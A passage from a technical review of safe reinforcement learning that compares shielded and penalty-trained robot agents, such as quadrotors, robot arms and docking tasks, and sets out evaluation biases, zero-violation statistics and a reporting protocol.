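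Some methods, such as SAILR (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021), are meant to produce agents that can do without their filter. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) describes SAILR as estimating the future constraint cost of the agent's proposed action and of a backup policy's action. If the proposal's cost is higher by more than a threshold, the backup action replaces it and the agent receives a penalty. With a threshold of 0.1, for example, SAILR would block a proposal with an estimated cost of 0.30 if the backup's cost was 0.05, but allow it if the backup's cost was 0.25. Hamilton and colleagues cite SAILR as a method whose agents perform optimally without safety checks once deployed. Their own results suggest that this requires a penalty strong enough to change what the agent proposes.

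### A filter added after training

A team that trains in simulation can also do the reverse, letting the agent commit violations while it learns and adding a filter when the robot goes into use. Cirrincione and Fagiolini (2026), in *Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems*, designed a controller for robot arms in this way. It uses a Lyapunov function, which measures how far the arm is from its intended motion and should keep falling. During training, a Lagrangian penalty discourages torques that make the function fall too slowly. In use, a filter projects every proposed torque τ onto those that meet the requirement, which takes the form b·τ ≤ c:

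executed torque = τ − max(0, b·τ − c) b / ‖b‖²

For a single joint with b = 2, c = 1 and a proposed torque of 0.8, the product of b and the torque is 1.6, which exceeds c by 0.6. The filter subtracts 0.6 × 2 / 4 = 0.3 and executes 0.5. The formula takes little enough computation to run at every step, but it fails if b is zero, when no torque can affect the function. The filter enforces stable tracking rather than obstacle avoidance, and Cirrincione and Fagiolini mainly report reductions in tracking error.

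Malaniya and colleagues attach a wrapper to a trained policy. At each step, the wrapper uses the policy's own value estimate to choose between the policy and a fallback controller known to reach the goal. They compare it with Lagrangian versions of PPO and TD3. However, the wrapper is designed to ensure that the system reaches a goal and stays there, and the tests measure how often the system does so, not whether it breaks any constraint on the way.

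The quadrotor study gives better evidence on constraint violations. In simulation, the agent trained with β = 0.1 and given its filter only for the test had no violations and a return of 210.3, less than 2% below that of the best agent trained with the filter. Adding the filter late therefore reduced the return only slightly, as long as the agent had first learned from a penalty.

An agent with no penalty worked less well with a new filter. It repeatedly tried to cross the boundary and the filter pushed it back, which made the controls oscillate. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues call this chattering and measure it by how abruptly the control inputs change. The measure was 16.4 for the agent with β = 0, compared with 3.2 for β = 1 and 3.8 for the filter-trained agent with α = 10. The violation penalty and the correction penalty both reduced chattering because they trained the agent to stay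 away from the boundary.

They then took agents trained in simulation, with noise and randomly varied dynamics, and flew them on a real Crazyflie. Each agent flew five times with the filter on. The drone had 15 seconds per flight to complete two laps, and a perfect flight would earn 375. The training violations in the table are from the simulator.

| Training | Violations in training | Return on the real drone |
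|---|---|---|
| No filter, β = 0 | 47.7% | 263.5 |
| No filter, β = 1 | 14.3% | 311.7 |
| Filter, α = 0.1 | 11.9% | 314.2 |
| Filter, α = 1 | 6.3% | 316.1 |
| Filter, α = 10 | 2.7% | 305.5 |

Returns in the real flights followed the same pattern as in simulation. The agent with β = 1 came within 1.5% of the best filter-trained agent's return, while the agent with no penalty had a much lower return. The published results for these flights don't include violation counts.

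The training violations are more surprising, because this time the filter let many through. Its constraints were soft, the simulator added unpredictable noise, and its model of the drone was linear and simplified. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also set its bound on model error at 0.0515, although the largest measured error was 0.1267, because they treated the biggest errors as outliers. With α = 0.1, the filter-trained agent violated the constraints on 11.9% of steps, barely fewer than the penalty-trained agent with β = 1, and both figures varied by more than ten percentage points between runs. Raising α to 10 cut the rate to 2.7%. When a filter is this imperfect, much of the safety during training has to come from what the agent has learned.

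In Hamilton and colleagues' docking experiments, adding a filter after training raised the docking rate in one case and lowered it in another. In the 2D task, agents with no safety training docked in 27% of episodes without a filter and 73% with the simulated replacement filter, which made about 190 corrections per episode. In the 3D task, penalty-trained agents docked in 80% of episodes without a filter, with about one violation per episode. Adding the simulated barrier filter reduced their docking rate to 3% because it overrode them on every step.

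## Evaluation choices that skew the comparison

The same two agents can differ greatly or hardly at all in measured safety violations, depending on what information each was given beforehand and when the researchers started counting. Most of the choices below favor the shielded agent, but several favor the penalty-trained one. In some cases, the published figures show how large the effect was.

### Unequal knowledge

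A shielded agent often has information that its baseline lacks, which favours the shield. The Gaussian-process shield, for example, starts with a backup controller and a region in which that controller is safe. Goodall and Belardinelli write that comparing it with CPO and PPO-Lagrangian is "not directly fair" and that the comparison favours the baselines in terms of assumptions. The baselines need less prior knowledge and so suit more systems, but in the experiment the extra knowledge helps the shield.

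Another imbalance in the same study is that the shielded agent practised inside its learned model of the dynamics, while CPO and PPO-Lagrangian learned only from steps in the environment. On cart-pole, the shielded agent's policy reached the best return more than ten times sooner, but simulated practice could produce much of that lead even without a shield. A closer baseline would keep the learning algorithm and the learned model but replace the shield with a Lagrangian penalty.

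Researchers can also give the baseline the same information as the shield. Haroon and colleagues did this by using the same prediction to trigger the override and the penalty. Researchers could do the same in Ascari and colleagues' city simulator by giving the Lagrangian agent the sensor readings that only the shield's logic program received. The agent could then learn that pedestrians are dangerous in general, instead of learning it cell by cell. Any remaining gap between the two agents would be better evidence that blocking actions helps.

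If a shield has a backup controller, that controller should also be tested alone as a baseline. Haroon and colleagues' controller, run alone at the shortest interval, kept all three of their smaller systems stable. On the pendulum, its typical tilt over a 50-second episode works out to about 0.2°, versus about 4.9° for the trained agent with the override. The trained agent's advantage was making about an eighth as many control decisions. Without this baseline, researchers can credit the agent with safety that came from the backup controller. This could easily happen with the hopping robot, where the Gaussian-process shield overrode the agent on every step.

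### Learning before the count begins

A learned filter needs training of its own, and a study that counts violations only after that training favours the filter. Oh and colleagues trained their filter, a safety policy, for two million steps, then compared the task agents after 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle. On Goal, the filter took 20 times as many steps to train as the agent it protected. Both stages ran in the same simulator, so there is no reason to treat a collision in the first stage as less serious than one in the second.

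The two million steps that the baselines did not get matter more for some than for others. Ordinary SAC's return had levelled off by the end of the comparison and its violations were becoming rare, so more training would probably have changed little. CPO was still learning, and at the 100,000-step mark it had used about 5% of the steps that the filter and the filtered agent had used together.

A filter used on several tasks can prevent more violations than its training causes. Suppose training the filter causes F violations, an unfiltered agent commits B violations on each new task, and the filter prevents all of them. The filter then reduces total violations if it is used on more than F/B tasks. With F = 3,000 and B = 150, for example, that means more than 20 tasks. Oh and colleagues don't report F, so this calculation can't be done for their filters.

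Ascari and colleagues also don't report how many steps their pretrained critic trained for or how many violations occurred during that training. Their online critic starts untrained, so its count includes the violations that occurred while it learned. Its reduction of 80% to 83% relative to the Lagrangian agent is therefore a sounder estimate than the near-total reduction with pretraining. The Lagrangian agent committed 773 violations on the large map in the tuning runs. If the main runs were similar, the online critic's agent committed about 130. A pretrained critic that needed more than 130 violations to train would be the worse choice for a single task.

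Safety filters are sometimes built with data from the baseline agents. For their real drone, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues fitted the filter's linear model to data from the baseline agents' unfiltered flights, using simulated flights for the filter used in training and real flights for the filter used in the final tests. The filtered agents thus benefited from unprotected flights, so a full count of their violations would include any that occurred in those flights.

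The fairer practice is to count all violations from the first step that any component learns from. Violations in simulation and on hardware need separate totals, because only those on hardware can cause physical damage.

### Unequal targets

Counting every violation as a failure favours the shield if the Lagrangian agent has a cost limit above zero, because that limit permits some violations. How much this matters depends on whether the agent committed violations because the limit allowed them.

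Ascari and colleagues set a violation limit of 0.05 for the large map. Each violation counts as 1 toward this limit and ends the episode, so the limit allows one violation in 20 episodes. The reward of 1 shrinks by 0.5% with each step, so the return on this map implies episodes of about 100 steps. The 500,000 training steps therefore contain roughly 5,000 episodes, in which the limit allows about 250 violations. The agent committed 773 in the tuning runs, so the limit explains only a minority of them.

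On the stochastic map, the limit was 0.02 violations per trip. Trips took about 34 steps, so the agent made nearly 15,000 of them and was allowed about 300 violations, but it committed only 77. It was probably below its limit for most of training, so the multiplier would have fallen towards zero and left little besides the lost reward to discourage violations. However, setting the limit to zero didn't help. The agents then committed between 86 and 95 violations, perhaps because most happened early, before the agents had learned the route.

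Scoring both agents on the rule the shield enforces also favours the shield. Haroon and colleagues did this by using the same tilt threshold to trigger the override and count violations. This kind of score can leave out other harms, such as the wrong button presses in Thumm and colleagues' tasks, which the penalty reduced and the shield didn't cover.

A fairer study would define violations by the harm researchers want to prevent, before anyone designs the shield. It would also train a penalty agent with a violation limit of zero, and for agents with a higher limit, report how far their violations exceed it.

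### Penalty tuning

A badly chosen penalty biases the comparison towards the shield. Choosing the penalty with the fewest violations doesn't solve this well, because an agent can avoid violations by giving up on the task. Ascari and colleagues published their full search for Lagrangian settings, which shows this clearly. The table gives violations over training on the large map, with final return in brackets, averaged over three seeds.

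| Cost limit | Step size 0.01 | Step size 0.02 | Step size 0.05 | Step size 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 817 (0.607) | 638 (0.405) | 370 (0.203) | 206 (0.000) |
| 0.05 | 828 (0.608) | 773 (0.602) | 339 (0.094) | 211 (0.000) |
| 0.15 | 864 (0.609) | 593 (0.408) | 329 (0.101) | 270 (0.000) |
| 0.3 | 835 (0.610) | 832 (0.606) | 481 (0.402) | 350 (0.164) |

With a limit of zero, a larger multiplier step cut violations from 817 to 206, but return fell from 0.607 to zero. The larger step mostly increased the number of agents that failed to learn the task. The intermediate returns, 0.405 and 0.203, average successful and failed agents. They are two-thirds and one-third of 0.607, and the published standard errors are what one would expect if two of the three agents, and then only one, had learned the task.

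The setting with the fewest violations in the top row was probably the most dangerous per episode. An agent that never reaches the goal can complete at most 625 safe episodes, so with 206 violations, about a quarter or more of its episodes end in one. By comparison, 817 violations in about 5,000 trips is roughly one in every six, ignoring the time spent learning the route.

Ascari and colleagues avoided this problem for the Lagrangian agent by choosing the setting with the fewest violations among those that solved the task. Six settings had a return above 0.6, and their violations ranged from 773 to 864. On the stochastic map, all 16 settings produced between 77 and 95 violations. Choosing a different one of these settings could not have closed a gap of 80% or more, so the shield's advantage over this baseline doesn't depend on a careless choice of settings.

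The fixed-penalty baseline is weaker. Ascari and colleagues tried six penalties from 0.1 to 1.0, with five seeds each, and kept the one with the fewest violations. On the stochastic map, violations fell from 112 at the smallest penalty to 94 at 0.9. On the large map, every penalty gave a return of zero and between 139 and 147 violations, so they were choosing among failed agents based on differences no larger than the noise. An option agent with no penalty solved that map. An agent with a penalty below 0.1 might have solved it too, with fewer violations, but they didn't test one.

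Other studies tuned one side more than the other. Oh and colleagues tuned the value-based filter's threshold but ran CPO exactly as its developers released it. They also state that all methods had the same model capacity, but their settings give SAC two layers of 256 units and CPO two layers of 64. Haroon and colleagues tried 11 weights on long intervals and chose among them based on the override agent's results. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues treated the two sides more evenly, trying four correction penalties and four violation penalties, but one violation penalty was zero and another subtracted only 1% of the maximum reward for a step.

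For a fair comparison, shielded and penalty-trained agents need the same number of tuning runs and the same selection rule, such as the highest return among settings that meet the safety target. The final evaluation should then use new seeds, because the best score in a search is usually due partly to luck.

### When training and episodes end

A short training budget favors agents that learn quickly. In these studies that often helps the shielded agent's return, as it did against CPO in Oh and colleagues' tests. A short budget can also make the penalty-trained agent look better on violation counts, because counting stops before its later violations. Oh and colleagues dealt with this by comparing all methods at the same number of steps and marking CPO's converged result separately.

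Another useful figure is the number of violations an agent commits before it first reaches a given return. Suppose one agent commits two violations per 1,000 steps and takes a million steps to reach that return, while another commits one per 1,000 and takes three million. The second looks safer when both are compared after the same number of steps, but it commits 3,000 violations before reaching the return, compared with 2,000 for the first.

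Picking the best of many saved policies also skews the comparison, because it makes an unstable agent look better than it is. In Haroon and colleagues' DQN experiments, the Lagrangian agents were the unstable ones. On the planar quadrotor, they had far more violations at the end of training than at the best checkpoint. That checkpoint was chosen by reward, which included the bonus for long intervals, so another checkpoint may have been much safer. An engineer would choose the checkpoint with the highest return among those that meet the safety target. A study can do the same for both agents, as long as it tests the chosen checkpoints on new episodes and also reports results for the final policies.

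Ending an episode at the first violation makes an unshielded agent look safer, because a robot that would have spent 60 steps in a hazard adds 1 violation to the total instead of 60. Ending the episode early also lowers the agent's return. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues let episodes continue after violations because the unfiltered agents failed to converge when violations ended the episodes.

Violation rates are not comparable between experiments that end an episode at the first violation and those that let it continue. The best penalty-trained drone was in violation on 67% of training steps, while Ascari and colleagues' Lagrangian car was in violation on only about 0.15% of steps. Much of this difference arises because the car's episodes stopped as soon as a violation occurred. Reporting both violating steps and violating episodes would make such results easier to interpret.

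### Test conditions and missing baselines

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested their drones from 100 randomly drawn starting states, discarding and replacing any from which the filter could find no safe plan. This favours the filter, because it is never tested from a state it cannot handle. It also hides how cautious the filter is, since other methods may have been able to recover from some of the rejected states.

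Filtering the starting states used in a test could hide many violations. If a filter rejects 20% of the states a drone would start from in use, and half of those lead to a violation, the drone violates its limits in 10% of flights even though the test showed none. A test is fairer if evaluators draw starting states from those expected in use, report how many the filter rejects, and give separate results for accepted and rejected states.

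Soft constraints make a filter's safety record harder to interpret. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found that softening their filter's limits improved the simulation results and made the real flights possible, but the proof for a filter with hard limits no longer applies. The simulated drone still violated its limits during training, for roughly one step in every two flights. How much safety was lost depends on how far the drone went past the limit. A violation of a millimetre and one of a metre add the same amount to a step count, so studies with soft constraints should also report the size of each violation.

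Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also left out CPO and Safe Explorer, two constrained methods that failed to converge. Safe Explorer corrects actions to prevent a violation on the next step only. They suggest that the task had too many dimensions and was too hard to make safe. It isn't clear which side the omission helps. If the methods can't learn the task, leaving them out makes the alternatives to filtering look better than they are. If they failed because of poor settings, the filter wasn't compared with its most serious competitors. To judge, readers need the settings, the number of training steps, and the violations that occurred in the failed runs.

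A shielded agent's failure to learn may also be due to the choice of algorithm. Haroon and colleagues report that PPO with the override never learned the pendulum task well. Its best average interval was about 0.09 seconds, while DQN reached 0.397 seconds. Researchers who tested only PPO might have concluded that the override prevents learning.

### Interventions plotted beside violations

A chart that compares one agent's interventions with another's violations can mislead in either direction, because it compares prevented dangers with real ones. Among Haroon and colleagues' final agents on the cart, the override agent had interventions on 11.61% of steps and the Lagrangian agent had violations on 0.26%, so such a chart would make the override agent look over 40 times as dangerous. For the best checkpoints on the planar quadrotor, it would make the override agent look about 18 times safer.

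Violations belong in one plot for all agents, including shielded agents with none, and shield interventions belong in a separate plot for the shielded agents only. Violations from tests with the shield turned off can go in the first plot under their own label.

### What zero observed violations proves

A clean test record doesn't mean that the risk is zero. Suppose each test episode has the same probability p of a violation, and the episodes are independent. The probability of seeing none in n episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still plausible, set this equal to 0.05:

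(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. The value is a 95% upper bound because, if the true risk were higher, a clean record would happen less than 5% of the time.

| Episodes with no violation | Exact upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
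| 500 | 0.60% | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% |

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested five trained agents per setting from 100 starting states each and saw no violations with the filter on. If the 500 flights count as independent, the risk of a violation could still be as high as 0.6% per flight. This bound applies only to flights like those tested, so it doesn't cover starting states that the filter rejected.

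It would be wrong to divide 3 by the 125,000 control steps in the flights, because steps within a flight are closely related. A drone that is safe at one moment is very likely to be safe a fiftieth of a second later. Flights by the same agent also share its weaknesses, so 500 flights by five agents provide less information about a sixth agent than tests of 500 separately trained agents would. For estimating how many newly trained agents would complete the whole test without a violation, n is 5, and up to 45% of them could fail.

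The same formula gives the length of test needed to support a claim. Goodall and Belardinelli's theory gives most of their tasks a safety probability of at least 0.98 per episode, and confirming this by testing alone would take 149 episodes without a violation. They use an equivalent formula to argue against shields that check each action by sampling possible futures, reporting that a risk of 0.00001 per step requires about 46,000 samples at 99% confidence. That number is correct for a risk of 0.0001, but the smaller risk requires about 460,000 samples, which strengthens their argument.

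Small tests can't distinguish between two fairly safe agents. If one has no violations in 100 episodes and the other has two, the first isn't clearly better. When two equally safe agents have two violations between them, both violations come from the same agent about half the time.

A valid proof establishes a shield's guarantee without thousands of tests. Tests are still useful for checking the proof's assumptions, such as the bound on model error, and a single violation would show that at least one is wrong.

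### A reporting protocol

A new study could follow these steps:

1. List what each agent and its safety mechanism know, including models, sensors and data from earlier runs. Test any backup controller alone.
2. Define a violation before designing the shield. State the unit, any tolerance, and whether the episode continues afterwards.
3. Use the same learning algorithm and network size for both agents. Include a Lagrangian agent with a cost limit of zero, and give it the shield's warning signal if possible.
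4. Give both sides the same number of tuning runs and the same selection rule. Publish the whole search, then use new seeds for the final comparison.
5. Count violations from the first step of any learning, with separate totals for filter training and task training, and for simulation and hardware.
6. Report results at a common budget and at convergence, for the final policy as well as any selected checkpoint. Say how many seeds learned the task and describe the runs that failed.
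7. Draw test states from those expected in use, and report the share that the filter rejects.
8. Test every shielded agent with the filter on and off, and report interventions separately from violations.
9. Next to every zero, give the number of independent episodes, the number of trained agents and the 95% upper bound.
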